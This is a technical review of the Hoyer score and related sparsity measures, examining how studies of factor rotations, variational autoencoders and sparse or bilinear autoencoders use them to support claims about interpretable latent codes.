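Here ‖z‖ₚ is the p-th root of the sum of |zᵢ|ᵖ. The score is 0 when all coordinates have equal magnitude and 1 when only one is non-zero. With p = 1 and q = 2, it is the Hoyer score. The paper recommends p = 2 and q = 4, which raises the score in the ten-entry example from 0.70 to 0.97.

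The paper also derives the score's limits for higher powers. If only q grows, ‖z‖_q approaches the largest magnitude and the score approaches a useful limit. If p and q grow together with a fixed gap between them, the score approaches 1 for every vector that has a single largest entry. For example, [0, 0, 4, 5] scores 0.59 with powers 1 and 2, but 0.96 with powers 20 and 21, although its two largest entries are nearly equal.

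With powers 2 and 4, the norm ratio depends only on uncentred kurtosis, so at a fixed length the new score ranks vectors exactly as that kurtosis does. It therefore fails Robin Hood too, and it also reverses some of the Hoyer score's rankings. For example, [0, 1, 3, 5] scores 0.64 and [0, 0, 1, 1] scores 0.54, while their Hoyer scores are 0.48 and 0.59. This may be acceptable for factor loadings, since analysts often disregard small values, but less so for latent codes, where weakly active latents can be meaningful.

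The paper tests the score as part of an Interpretability Index, the square root of the explained variance times the average sparsity of the factors. The average gives more weight to factors that explain more variance. The test covers five standard datasets, each with the unrotated solution and ten rotations. Rotating the factors doesn't change the explained variance, so within each dataset the index ranks the solutions by sparsity alone. Among the solutions within 5% of the best index, the paper picks the one that fails the fewest of a separate set of checks. One check requires every variable to have a loading of at most 0.10 in absolute value on at least one factor.

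| Dataset | Index for Varimax, a classical rotation | Highest index | Fewest failed checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine chemistry | 0.488 | 0.520 (Promax) | Promax, 51.3% |
| Psychological tests | 0.440 | 0.489 (Infomax) | Geomin, 3.3% |
| Breast cancer | 0.481 | 0.508 (Promax) | Geomin, Infomax and Oblimin, 48.0% |
| Boston housing | 0.511 | 0.601 (Promax) | Geomin, 24.6% |
| Personality items | 0.477 | 0.496 (Promax) | Geomin, 6.0% |

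The rotation with the highest index failed the fewest checks on only one of the five datasets. By these checks, the index was good for shortlisting rotations but poor at identifying the best one. The paper supports some of its choices with earlier findings about the data, such as four correlated abilities in the psychological tests. It does not have analysts rate the solutions, nor does it repeat the comparison with Hoyer's norms, so the advantage of powers 2 and 4 is supported only by the mathematical argument and examples.

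### Choosing a measure

| Question | Suitable measure | Main caution |
|---|---|---|
| How many latents does a reader have to look at for one input? | L0, if inactive latents are exactly zero | Counts weak and strong activations equally |
| How many latents account for most of the code's magnitude? | R², the effective number | Many faint values can inflate it |
| Which of two equally wide codes has its magnitude concentrated in fewer latents? | Hoyer score | Can rise because one active latent gets weaker |
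| How selective is a latent, measured on samples of different sizes? | Gini index, 1 − R/√d or Treves–Rolls sparseness | Unreliable for rare latents in small samples |
| Does one value dominate, whatever the small ones do? | Norm ratio with powers 2 and 4 | Discounts faint but meaningful latents |
| Does a latent's activation have heavier tails than a normal distribution? | Excess kurtosis over inputs | Can rank half-empty vectors as the least sparse |
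| Does an SAE use its latents evenly across a dataset? | Gini index or entropy of each latent's total activation | Here a high Gini index is undesirable |

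## How have studies of variational autoencoders used the score?

Most papers on VAEs that report a Hoyer score use it to show that a new prior or training method makes codes sparser. Mathieu and colleagues set this pattern in 2019. Later papers used their formula but did not always follow the rest of their procedure.

### A sparse prior for images of clothing

Mathieu and colleagues replaced the normal prior of a VAE with a mixture of two normal distributions. With probability γ, a latent is "off" and has a variance of 0.05. Otherwise, it is "on" and has a variance of 1. They compared γ = 0.8, which leaves about a fifth of the latents on, with γ = 0, the usual normal prior.

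The Kullback–Leibler penalty in a VAE compares the prior with the encoder's distribution for one input at a time. To make the codes of the whole dataset follow the prior as well, they added a divergence term. The full objective, which training maximises, is

expected log-likelihood of the input − β · (Kullback–Leibler penalty) − α · (divergence between all codes and the prior).

Their divergence was the maximum mean discrepancy, which measures how much two sets of samples differ. Comparing whole codes made the gradients too noisy for training, so they compared the distributions one latent at a time.

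They point out that this leaves a loophole. A fifth of the images could have all their latents on and the rest all off. Each latent would then have the right distribution, but no code would be sparse. They argue that training avoids this because when all of an image's latents are near zero, little information about the image gets through the encoder's noise.

The Hoyer score can be used to check that argument. With 50 latents, independent draws from the γ = 0.8 prior have an expected score of about 0.42. In the loophole, every code is a Gaussian vector at one of two scales. Scale does not affect the score, so the average would be about 0.23, the same as for a normal prior. (These values are calculated from the prior and are not published results.) Even a perfect match to this prior gives only a moderate score when the codes are samples, because the "off" latents are not exactly zero. If they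 were, the expected score would be about 0.74.

They trained the model on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 70,000 greyscale images in ten classes of clothing, with 50 latents and eight networks per setting. For each network, they averaged the scores of all images, with each latent normalised by its standard deviation. They plot the results without listing the values:

- **Prior:** changing γ from 0 to 0.8 raised the score substantially.
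- **Divergence term:** with γ = 0.8, the score was much lower at α = 0 than at positive values of α. It dropped slightly at very large α, possibly because of the loophole.
- **Kullback–Leibler penalty:** the score was lower when β was either too small or too large.
- **Reconstruction:** the sparse prior generally did no harm. Large values of α made reconstruction slightly worse, but raising β did so much faster.

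This is a sound use of the score. The dimension, data and normalisation stay the same, so the comparison shows that the prior and the divergence term made the codes sparser.

The evidence for interpretability comes from one network with α = 1000, β = 1 and γ = 0.8. Mathieu and colleagues plotted the average magnitude of every latent for each class, and found that trousers, dresses and shirts mostly used different latents. For individual images, they then increased the magnitude of one latent with a large value by up to 1 while keeping the others fixed. One latent changed the gap between trouser legs, another changed the width of a dress's top or collar, and a third changed how loose a shirt was. A fourth changed the style of sleeves on T-shirts, dresses and coats.

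The class plots add information to the Hoyer score, because the average over a class is concentrated in a few latents only if different images of that class use the same ones. The interpolations are weaker evidence, because the paper shows four selected examples and no matching set for the network with a normal prior. Without that comparison, they show that some latents in a sparse code are meaningful, but not that sparsity made them so.

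The paper also measures disentanglement, but on images of simple shapes and with different priors. It reports no Hoyer scores for those models, and its sparse models were trained on Fashion-MNIST, which has no known factors to check them against. None of its models therefore has both a sparsity score and a separate interpretability score. Mathieu and colleagues also warn that even when the codes match the prior, similar images can get unrelated codes if the encoder adds too little noise, and the code becomes a lookup table.

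### Papers that reused the score

*Differentially Private Variational Autoencoders with Term-wise Gradient Aggregation* (2020) used the same encoder and decoder, 50 latents and the same normalised score. Differential privacy limits how much a trained model can reveal about any one training example, usually by adding noise during training. The divergence term still raised the score with privacy, though not as far as in a model without it. The paper used the score only to measure whether a training method reached its target.

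*The Variational InfoMax Learning Objective* (2020) treats sparsity and clustering as two signs that a representation separates the hidden factors in the data. It measures clustering by how well clusters of codes match the true classes. With two latents and images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, the paper's method had the highest Hoyer score, 0.328, which the paper counts in its favour. But two coordinates of independent Gaussian noise have an expected score of 0.340, so 0.328 is no evidence of sparsity, even if the other methods scored lower. The clustering result, an adjusted Rand index of 0.901 (where 1 is perfect agreement), is much better evidence that the codes reflect the digits.

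*On Incorporating Inductive Biases into VAEs* (2021) also tested a model on Fashion-MNIST, called InteL-VAE. Raising the model's sparsity parameter increased the Hoyer score to very high levels. Up to a certain setting, the model also generated better images than an ordinary VAE, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images. Classifiers trained on InteL-VAE's codes usually did better than those trained on other models' codes, especially with few labelled examples, which supports the claim that the codes are useful. Fewer than 10% of the latents were active on average for each of three example classes. The paper calls the representations "sparse and intuitive", but its evidence that they are intuitive comes from the class plots rather than the classifiers.

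### Sentence codes and text classification

Prokhorov and colleagues asked whether the gains on images would carry over to text. They tested Mathieu and colleagues' model and proposed their own, the hierarchical sparse VAE (HSVAE). In the HSVAE, the encoder outputs an "off" probability for each latent of each text, instead of using one value of γ for all of them. An "off" latent comes from a distribution concentrated at zero. The prior on these probabilities is a Beta distribution, whose two parameters set how many latents should be off.

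The HSVAE study used Yelp reviews with five sentiment classes, DBpedia texts with 14 topics, and Yahoo texts with ten. It averaged the Hoyer score over one normalised sample per text. The model of Mathieu and colleagues did not reach a steady level of sparsity at any setting tested, while the two Beta parameters reliably controlled the HSVAE's score. Penalising the L1 or L2 norm of the encoder's outputs did not raise the score above that of an ordinary VAE.

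To test what the codes contained, they froze each encoder and trained a small classifier on its codes. They compared only models with similar reconstruction losses, so that a sparse code would not lose simply because it stored less of the text. The results depended on the number of latents:

- **32 latents:** sparse and dense codes were generally about equally accurate. The HSVAE was slightly worse on Yelp. The model of Mathieu and colleagues was slightly more accurate than the HSVAE, but less sparse.
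- **768 latents:** all the VAEs were almost equally accurate, with the HSVAE slightly ahead on DBpedia.

The paper's introduction describes the correlation between sparsity and accuracy as negative, but the paper describes the results more favourably, as "on par". Under either description, higher sparsity scores did not generally improve accuracy. Accuracy also measures the information in the latents, not their interpretability, since a classifier can use a combination of latents that no person could describe.

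The analysis of class patterns comes closer to measuring interpretability. For each text, Prokhorov and colleagues rounded the "off" probabilities to 0 or 1, then averaged them within each class. With 32 latents, the classes had different patterns on DBpedia and Yahoo but not on Yelp. With 768 latents, the patterns differed on Yelp too, at least in the 32 latents they show.

They attribute the difference to how easily words alone separate the classes. Word frequencies differed most between classes on DBpedia and least on Yelp. A VAE learns without labels and keeps what helps it rebuild the text, so a short code may leave out sentiment if sentiment has little effect on word choice. A reader can therefore learn something about the topic from which latents are off in one corpus, but nothing about sentiment in another, even when both codes are sparse. The paper does not examine what individual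 latents mean.

### Dictionary coefficients for speech

Sadeghi and Magron (2022), in *A Sparsity-promoting Dictionary Model for Variational Autoencoders*, wrote the vector that enters the decoder as z = Da, where D is a fixed matrix, or dictionary, and a is a vector of coefficients that the encoder produces. They made the coefficients sparse, rather than z, and computed the Hoyer score on them. This is reasonable because the model is equivalent to a VAE whose latent code is a and whose decoder first multiplies a by D. For the ordinary VAE in their comparison, they scored z.

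Their prior gives each coefficient its own variance for each input, and training sets this variance to its best value, μ² + σ², where μ and σ are the encoder's mean and standard deviation. Substituting this into the Kullback–Leibler formula leaves a penalty of

½ ln(1 + μ²/σ²)

per coefficient. Suppose σ is 1 for two coefficients. Means of (10, 0) give a total penalty of 2.31, while (7.07, 7.07), which has the same length, gives 3.93. The penalty therefore favours putting the length into one coefficient. Under a standard normal prior, both cost 50.

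They used about eight hours of English speech from 56 speakers and held out some of the speakers for testing. They compared the new model with an ordinary VAE and with Tonolini and colleagues' variational sparse coding (VSC), a VAE whose prior makes each latent exactly zero with a chosen probability. PESQ, a standard measure of perceived speech quality, has a maximum of 4.5. The table's last column gives the effective number of active coordinates implied by each average score, assuming the formula used the length of the scored vector.

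| Model | Length of z | Length of scored vector | PESQ | Hoyer score | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary VAE | 32 | 32 | 3.29 | 0.40 | 14 |
| Ordinary VAE | 64 | 64 | 3.26 | 0.56 | 17 |
| VSC, 5% of latents on in the prior | 32 | 32 | 3.00 | 0.57 | 9 |
| VSC, 5% of latents on in the prior | 64 | 64 | 3.25 | 0.51 | 20 |
| New prior, no dictionary (D = identity) | 32 | 32 | 3.33 | 0.64 | 7 |
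| New prior, no dictionary (D = identity) | 64 | 64 | 3.45 | 0.73 | 8 |
| New prior, cosine dictionary | 32 | 64 | 3.32 | 0.87 | 4 |
| New prior, cosine dictionary | 64 | 64 | 3.33 | 0.76 | 7 |

The ordinary VAE's score rises from 0.40 to 0.56 when the code doubles in length, although its effective number of active latents increases slightly. When codes of the same length are compared, the new prior has a clear advantage. If the dictionary is the identity matrix, z and a are the same, so the model differs from the ordinary VAE only in its prior. Its score and speech quality are both higher than the ordinary VAE's.

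The VSC results show why it helps to measure sparsity instead of relying on the setting. With 64 latents, the sparsest setting scored lower than both the ordinary VAE and VSC with 50% of latents on in the prior (0.65).

Differences in scale between latents can distort these comparisons. Sadeghi and Magron do not mention dividing the latents by their standard deviations, and their penalty depends only on the ratio of μ to σ. With the identity dictionary, multiplying one coefficient's μ and σ by the same factor and dividing the matching decoder weights by it therefore changes the Hoyer score but not the objective. An SAE whose decoder directions have no fixed length allows the same rescaling. Training may keep the coefficients on similar scales, but the objective does not require it.

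The paper concludes that the method improves interpretability. It supports this with the sparsity score and with earlier work that links sparsity to interpretability. It does not examine what any coefficient represents in speech, for example by changing one and listening to the result.

### Binary codes

*Bayesian Beta-Bernoulli Process Sparse Coding with Deep Neural Networks* (Mittal, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses codes made only of zeros and ones, and has no encoder network. To encode an image, its algorithm starts with all latents at zero and repeatedly switches on the one that most improves the objective, until no further latent helps. The prior learns how often each latent is on and penalises rarely used ones. For real-valued images, a separate variable stores the overall brightness scale, so a brighter copy of an image can have the same code.

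They compared these codes with those of VAEs on held-out images. In the table, the error is a negative log-likelihood for the first row and a mean squared error for the others. CIFAR-10 is a set of small colour photographs.

| Data | Hoyer score, VAE | Hoyer score, binary code | Error, VAE | Error, binary code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, binary pixels (VAE with discrete latents) | 0.40 | 0.93 | 81.55 | 82.16 |
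| MNIST | 0.83 | 0.86 | 16.94 | 8.51 |
| MNIST, randomly rescaled | 0.72 | 0.86 | 32.92 | 9.18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 79.15 | 75.88 |

The Hoyer score of a binary code depends only on its length K and the number k of active latents, and k would be easier to interpret. The paper leaves its model settings to a supplement, so readers cannot calculate k from the main text alone. If K were 256, for instance, a score of 0.86 would mean about 10 active latents and 0.96 about three. But if the CIFAR-10 model had a much longer code, the two scores could come from similar values of k.

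Mittal and colleagues scored the means from the VAEs' encoders without dividing them by the standard deviation. This may explain how an ordinary VAE with no sparse prior scored 0.83 on MNIST. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) points out that a VAE latent that is inactive for some inputs tends to be inactive for all of them. A long code with Gaussian means in about 5% of its latents and zeros in the rest would score about 0.83, even if every image used the same 5%. That would make it a smaller code padded with zeros, without the sparsity that comes from different images activating different latents.

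This padding raises the VAE's score, and so does the unequal size of its active latents, because k unequal values score higher than k values that all equal one. Neither effect can therefore explain why the binary codes scored higher. Small non-zero means in the unused latents could explain part of the gap, since they lower the VAE's score.

Mittal and colleagues mainly claim that their codes are sparser and reconstruct the data well. They also show examples of latents that activate differently for different image classes, and groups of topics that a version of the model found in newsgroup posts. They report no Hoyer score for the newsgroup model, so readers cannot tell from the topics whether a higher score makes a code more interpretable.

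### Sparse codes that differ within a class

Sangari Abiz, Hosseini and Araabi (2025), in *Enhancing Interpretability of Sparse Latent Representations with Class Information*, point out that VSC makes the code of each image sparse but may activate different latents for two images of the same class. Someone who has learned what the active latents mean for one image of a boot may then have to learn what other latents mean for the next.

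An average Hoyer score does not measure whether latents have a consistent meaning across inputs. Shuffling each input's latents in a different way destroys any such meaning but leaves every population score unchanged.

Their solution uses class labels in training. For every image, VSC's encoder outputs the probability that each latent is active. For pairs of images from the same class, the new loss term sums the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these probabilities over all latents. The divergence is zero when the two probabilities are equal, 0.37 when they are 0.9 and 0.1, and at its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) when they are 1 and 0. Sparsity still comes from VSC's prior. The new term does not itself favour sparse codes, because it would also be zero if every latent were always active.

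Sangari Abiz and colleagues report no Hoyer score in comparing their model with VSC. They use three other kinds of evidence on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST:

1. Heat maps show the average activation probability of each latent in each class. The active latents were much more consistent within classes than with VSC.
2. Traversals show how an image changes when one latent changes. One latent controlled the thickness of all digits, while another moved the crossing point of the strokes in 4 and 9. On Fashion-MNIST, one changed the length of upper-body clothing and another the heels of shoes.
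3. Correlations compare the activation patterns of different classes. Related classes, such as boots, sandals and sneakers, had more similar patterns than unrelated ones.

The heat maps mostly confirm that training worked, because the loss term directly rewards consistency within a class. The correlations are more informative, since the loss contains no information about which classes are similar, such as boots and sneakers. The traversals are again selected examples, but the paper also shows some for the baseline, plain VSC. It had latents for the rotation and vertical compression of digits, and one for the size of the lower loop in 3 and 5. On Fashion-MNIST, however, two of its latents were active for every class without controlling any common feature that the authors could identify. VSC's sparse codes were therefore partly interpretable, and adding labels seems to have helped. The paper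 includes no human ratings of the two models' latents, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### What supports the interpretability claims

The table covers the four studies with detailed Hoyer results and the 2025 study without one.

| Study | Codes scored | Latents | Divided by standard deviation | Evidence about interpretability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathieu and colleagues | Unclear whether means or samples | 50 | Yes | Class plots and four selected interpolations |
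| Prokhorov and colleagues | One sample per text | 32 and 768 | Yes | Separate tests of class information, not of single latents |
| Sadeghi and Magron | Dictionary coefficients, or z for the other models | 32 and 64 | Not stated | Inferred from sparsity |
| Mittal and colleagues | Binary codes, or means for VAEs | In a supplement | Not stated | Selected examples, with no link to the score |
| Sangari Abiz and colleagues | None | – | – | Heat maps, class correlations and selected traversals |

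None of the four studies that report Hoyer scores had people interpret the codes or compared the scored codes with known factors. The separate tests by Prokhorov and colleagues are the most systematic, but they measure only whether a code reflects the class of a text, a small part of what a reader might want to know. None of the four studies provides the data to plot interpretability against the Hoyer score, even for a handful of models.

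Scores are comparable only within a study, and sometimes not even there. Ordinary VAEs with continuous latents and no sparse prior scored 0.40 and 0.56 on speech and between 0.72 and 0.83 on images. If their latents followed a normal distribution across the dataset, normalised samples would score only about 0.20 to 0.25 for most of these code lengths. The choice of procedure can therefore change the score by more than a new prior does in many of the comparisons. The safest results are from Mathieu and colleagues, who compared different values of γ, α and β, and Prokhorov and colleagues, who compared models with the same number of latents and similar reconstruction loss.

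Even if the formula were corrected for length, not all the other scores would be comparable, because changing the number of latents also changes what a model learns. *Inferring response times of perceptual decisions with Poisson variational autoencoders* (2025) trained models with between 2 and 2,048 latents and measured the lifetime sparsity of each latent with a rescaled form of Treves–Rolls sparseness. That formula depends on the number of images, not the number of latents. Sparsity still rose with the number of latents, so individual latents were more selective in models with more latents.

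## How is the score used with sparse autoencoders and on network activations?

Some researchers use the Hoyer measure while training an autoencoder, to penalize dense activations. Others compute it after training to describe the model. A high score is weaker evidence about a model that was trained to produce one. ReLU and TopK SAEs have latents that are exactly zero, so researchers can report L0 instead. The Hoyer measure is more useful as a replacement for the L1 penalty, and for models whose latents are never exactly zero.

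### How an L1 penalty shrinks latents

Suppose an SAE has one active latent with value z, its decoder direction has length 1, and z = 5 reconstructs the input exactly. With an L1 penalty of weight λ, training minimises (5 − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = 5 − λ/2. If λ is 1, the latent settles at 4.5, because this lowers the penalty by 0.5 and adds only 0.25 to the squared error.

When the decoder directions are perpendicular, the L1 penalty reduces every active latent by the same amount and sets any latent whose correct value is below λ/2 to zero. Researchers call this bias "shrinkage". Raising λ to get fewer active latents also makes the remaining ones less accurate. Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed their Gated SAE to avoid this problem by applying the L1 penalty only to the part of the encoder that selects the active latents, not to the part that sets their strength.

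Shrinkage raises the Hoyer score too. Subtracting 0.5 from each active latent in [0, 1, 3, 5] gives [0, 0.5, 2.5, 4.5] and raises the score from 0.479 to 0.550. The same three latents are active, but their values are now too low.

### What changes when the penalty is a ratio

Halving a code halves its L1 norm but leaves the norm ratio R = L1/L2 unchanged, so a penalty on R does not push the model to shrink the whole code. The gradient of R is perpendicular to the code, because a small step along the code's own direction only rescales it and leaves R unchanged.

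The L1 penalty pushes every active latent down at the same rate. For a non-negative code, its gradient is 1 for each active latent, and the part of this gradient that points along the code has length R. Removing that part and dividing the rest by L2 gives the gradient of R:

∂R/∂zⱼ = (1 − L1 · zⱼ/L2²) / L2.

For [0, 1, 3, 5], the gradient is 0.126 for the latent with value 1, 0.039 for the latent with value 3 and −0.048 for the latent with value 5. Gradient descent therefore lowers the two smaller nonzero latents and raises the largest. Multiplying each gradient by its latent's value and summing the products gives 0.126 + 0.116 − 0.242 = 0, so the length of the code stays the same to first order.

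The gradient rotates the vector towards the nearest axis, as Yang and colleagues say. However, they also describe the gradient as "purely radial", which would mean that it points along the vector and changes only its length. By their own formula, it is perpendicular to the vector.

A ratio penalty removes the pressure on the length of the code, but individual latents can still end up with the wrong values. Suppose two latents have perpendicular decoder directions and correct values of 5 and 1. Minimising the squared error plus each penalty gives:

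| Penalty | Strong latent | Weak latent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 1 |
| L1, with λ = 1 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| R, with λ = 5 | 5.05 | 0.57 |

At these settings the two penalties weaken the second latent by similar amounts. The ratio leaves the strong latent almost correct, but slightly too large instead of too small. If only one latent is active, R is 1 whatever that latent's value, so the penalty has no effect on it. But when two concepts are present, R favours the stronger one, whether or not it is more meaningful.

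Although R does not depend on the scale of a code, multiplying the code by ten makes the gradient of R ten times smaller, so the same λ has less influence on a model with large activations. Researchers who reuse a value of λ on another network or layer therefore need to normalise the inputs in the same way.

### Hoyer-Square

Yang and colleagues penalise the square of the ratio, which they call Hoyer-Square:

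R² = (Σ|zᵢ|)² / Σzᵢ².

The square, R², is the effective number of active coordinates. Its gradient is 2R times the gradient of R, so it points in the same direction but is larger by a factor that grows as the vector gets denser. With equal activations, going from one active latent to two adds 1 to R² and 0.41 to R. Going from 100 to 101 still adds 1 to R², but only 0.05 to R. A penalty on R therefore barely discourages adding another latent to a code that is already dense.

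Hoyer-Square was chosen because it has the same range as L0, and it was applied to the weights of networks, not to latent codes. On a small classifier of handwritten digits with 266,200 weights, Hoyer-Square left 4,600 non-zero weights and R left 6,000, both at an accuracy of 98.4%. On a convolutional network with 430,500 weights, they left 3,500 and 4,000, both at 99.2%.

Yang and colleagues obtained these counts after setting all weights below a small threshold to zero and retraining the others without the penalty. An SAE with a ReLU does not need this step, because the ReLU already produces exact zeros.

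Applying the penalty to codes instead of weights also requires choosing an axis, because a layer has one set of weights but an autoencoder produces a code for every input. The penalty can apply to each code, which encourages population sparsity, or to each latent's values across a batch, which encourages lifetime sparsity.

### A test on a model that plays Othello

Informal experiments on OthelloGPT included a version of Hoyer-Square for SAE codes. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained to predict legal moves from a game's record. Linear classifiers can predict most of the board from its activations, so researchers know some of the concepts an SAE should find.

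The SAEs took the model's activations after layer 3 as input. The test counted how many of 180 facts about the board, such as "this square holds an enemy piece", had a latent that detected them well, using an AUROC threshold of 0.9. A latent's AUROC for a fact is the probability that the latent is more active on a random position where the fact is true than on a random position where it is false.

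One of the losses was R²/d, computed for each code, which is Hoyer-Square divided by the number of latents. For each method, the table gives the SAE that detected the most facts:

| Method | Facts detected | Unexplained variance |
|---|---|---|
| No sparsity penalty | 1 | not given |
| R²/d | 21 | 7.7% |
| Penalty on all but the k largest latents | 28 | 12.3% |
| L1 | 29 | not given |
| TopK | 34 | 13.2% |
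| Smooth approximation to L0 | 38 | 7.9% |
| Like leaky TopK, with k chosen for each input | 43 | 18.5% |
| Leaky TopK, which scales down the other latents instead of removing them | 45 | 13.2% |

The ratio did much better than no penalty but worse than L1. This may be partly because the AUROC depends only on the order of a latent's activations. A latent whose activations are 10% too small on every input has the same AUROC as a correct one, so avoiding that kind of error doesn't improve the result.

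The SAEs also differed in sparsity. With the R²/d penalty, 25.7% of latents were active on average, which is very dense for an SAE. The settings came from a short search guided by intuition, so a better choice of λ might change the ranking. The test also doesn't cover latents that track something other than the state of a single square, such as a line of white pieces.

### Bilinear autoencoders

Dooms and Gauderis penalise the Hoyer density, 1 − H, in bilinear autoencoders. Each bilinear latent is the product of two weighted sums of the input's coordinates, whereas a latent in an ordinary SAE starts from one. Bilinear latents don't pass through a ReLU, so they can be negative and are rarely exactly zero, and L0 would count almost all of them as active.

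The autoencoder reconstructs the products of all pairs of coordinates of the input x, rather than x itself. For x = (1, 2), the target is 1, 2, 2 and 4. An input of 1,024 numbers has about a million such products, far more than the model's 16,384 latents, so the model cannot simply copy its target, even without a sparsity penalty.

Dooms and Gauderis chose the Hoyer density because an L1 penalty pushes all activations towards zero and can leave latents dead. They compute it for each latent across all tokens in a batch, so it measures lifetime sparsity. Rescaling a latent does not change this score, so the model cannot lower the penalty by enlarging some latents and shrinking others, as it can when the penalty is computed on each code.

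Lifetime sparsity alone does not ensure that few latents are active on each token, because all the latents could be active on the same few tokens. Only the reconstruction error discourages this.

Two details of the paper make its settings hard to reuse:

- **Vector length:** the printed formula normalises by the number of latents, although the vector has one entry per token. With the listed settings, 16,384 latents and 32 × 2 texts of 256 tokens, the two numbers happen to be equal.
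- **Penalty strength:** the printed objective adds up the densities of all latents, but the pseudocode averages them. With the same coefficient α, the sum would be 16,384 times as strong a penalty as the average.

### How much sparser did the latents become?

On layer 18 of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, raising α from 0 to 0.1 lowered the density from 0.6 to 0.2 without making reconstruction worse. Higher values of α increased the reconstruction error.

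The starting density of 0.6, measured without a penalty, is about what chance would produce. Gaussian values have a density of about 0.8, but a bilinear latent is a product of two sums. If both sums are Gaussian with mean 0, their product has a density between 0.57 and 0.64, depending on how strongly they correlate. The starting density therefore doesn't show that the latents were already selective. The density then drops to 0.2, which is well below this baseline.

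The corrected bound on the density of a vector with k non-zero values out of n is (√k − 1)/(√n − 1). For n = 16,384, a latent must therefore be active on at least about 4% of the tokens to reach a density of 0.2, and about 36% to reach 0.6. The paper's bound of k/n would put these minimums at 20% and 60%, which makes the latents seem much less selective than they may be.

In some cases the penalty even improved reconstruction, and Dooms and Gauderis suggest that the model is learning naturally sparse features. The penalty may instead have helped training, since each basic model trained for only about ten minutes.

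About 2% of latents remained dense even at α = 1. In a variant of the model that sorts latents by their importance for reconstruction, these dense latents moved to the front. The latents with the lowest Hoyer scores were therefore among the most useful for reconstruction.

### Looking for low scores

Dooms and Gauderis also use the Hoyer density to find groups of latents that work together. In another variant, a matrix describes how strongly each latent interacts with every other. They raise each row's entries to the fourth power and look for rows with a high density, meaning a low Hoyer score.

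Raising the interactions to the fourth power makes a large difference. Suppose one latent's interactions are [1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1] and another's are [1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3]. Without the fourth power, the densities are 0.55 and 0.69, so the second row looks more like a group. With it, the densities are 0.38 and 0.02, so only the row with two strong interactions stands out.

They then combine the ten strongest latents in a row and plot the inputs along the three directions that matter most to the combination. In one plot, the first digits of years form a circle. A group of latents like this can represent a concept that no single latent captures, and the search finds the group by its low sparsity.

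### A learned offset

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* corrects the normalisation and subtracts a learned offset from each latent before computing the density. If a latent has the values (8, 5, 5, 5) on four tokens, its density is 0.95. Subtracting an offset of 5 gives (3, 0, 0, 0), which has a density of 0. The penalty then favours latents that stay close to one value on most tokens, whether or not that value is zero.

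But the offset applies only to the penalty. The reconstruction still uses the original value of 5, so this latent contributes to every token even though its density is 0. Such a score measures how rarely a latent departs from its usual value. To explain a single input with few latents, a reader needs to know how rarely each latent contributes, which the score no longer measures.

The paper's pseudocode omits the offset, and so does the formula for the density shown in its online latent viewer. Readers cannot tell from these whether the reported models used the offset.

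The paper compares three kinds of latents, which differ in how many products each can combine. An atomic latent is a single product. A composite latent adds up a few products, about 16 on average with the paper's settings. A quadratic latent can combine all 16,384 products. In every even-numbered layer tested in Qwen3.5-0.8B, the quadratic latents had the lowest reconstruction error and the atomic latents the highest.

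Rotating the whole code of quadratic latents leaves the reconstruction unchanged, because the decoder is the transpose of the encoder and undoes the rotation. The density penalty is therefore the only term in the objective that favours one basis for the latents over another.

In the paper's stability results, models that differed only in the penalty strength α had just 15% to 50% agreement between individual latents. The spaces spanned by all their latents agreed by more than 90% when the models had similar sparsity. Changing α may therefore give much the same reconstruction from latents that need different descriptions.

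### Evidence that bilinear latents are interpretable

Both papers rely on looking at examples. Dooms and Gauderis inspected about 50 candidate groups in about an hour and show the most interesting ones. Roughly half of the candidates had some nonlinear structure.

Dooms and Gauderis also show the first four latents without selection. One responds to conjunctions, one to conditional clauses and one to the words "at the". The remaining one responds to words such as "world" and "global" on one side, and "believe" and "think" on the other. They suspect that these two groups of words share a latent without any deeper connection in meaning.

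Another example is a latent for possessive pronouns. Of its 128,000 activations, 99% were smaller than 0.00002. The text describes this latent as coming from a model without a sparsity penalty, but the caption gives α = 1. If the text is right, a very selective latent appeared without a penalty on Hoyer density.

*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* puts all 8,192 latents of a composite model online. One latent activates on references to the United States, and another places the word "drug" between coffee, smoking and alcohol. A language model labelled the 20 most important latents in a single pass, and the paper describes these labels as unevaluated.

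One of the paper's latents is positive for "for example" and "for instance", and negative for "for" in other contexts. The Hoyer density doesn't depend on signs, so a latent with two opposite meanings can get the same score as one with a single meaning.

The paper also shows six latents "to avoid selection bias". These are the first few by number, skipping two that the paper calls dense and uninteresting. About 10% of the latents are dense, and with those left out, these examples can't show whether dense latents are harder to interpret than sparse ones.

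Neither paper uses human ratings or automated scores to compare the interpretability of latents at different values of α. The results support using the Hoyer density to make latents selective with little downside. The link to interpretability comes from the general argument for sparsity and from the examples.

### Scoring the concepts instead of the code

In *Mechanistic Interpretability with Sparse Autoencoder Neural Operators*, Tolooshams, Shen and Anandkumar (2025) compute the Hoyer score after training. They apply it to the learned concepts, which are the patterns an SAE adds together to rebuild an image, rather than to the latent codes. A score near 1 is meant to identify a pattern confined to a small part of the image, much as in Hoyer's work on faces.

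Their model, the SAE-FNO, gives each concept a map of activations across the image instead of a single number. To encode an image, it works in three steps:

1. It computes a map for every concept.
2. It keeps the k maps with the largest L2 norms and sets the others to zero.
3. Within each of these maps, it keeps only some positions.

The decoder then places each concept's pattern at its active positions and sums the placed patterns. If a handwritten digit moves across the image, the same concepts can stay active while only their positions change. An ordinary SAE cannot move a pattern, and in this test its active latents changed from one frame to the next.

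When Tolooshams and colleagues trained models with different values of k, the Hoyer scores of the SAE-FNO's concepts stayed stable, while those of an ordinary SAE and a convolutional SAE changed considerably. They infer that the SAE-FNO can use more concepts at a time without changing the kind of concepts it learns, though they do not claim that the concepts themselves stay the same.

To check that separately, they matched the concepts of a model with k = 50 to those of models with larger k. As k grew, the share with a close match held steady for the SAE-FNO but fell quickly for the ordinary SAE. On 8×8-pixel images, the ordinary SAE's concepts also visibly lost their structure as k rose from 25 to 200.

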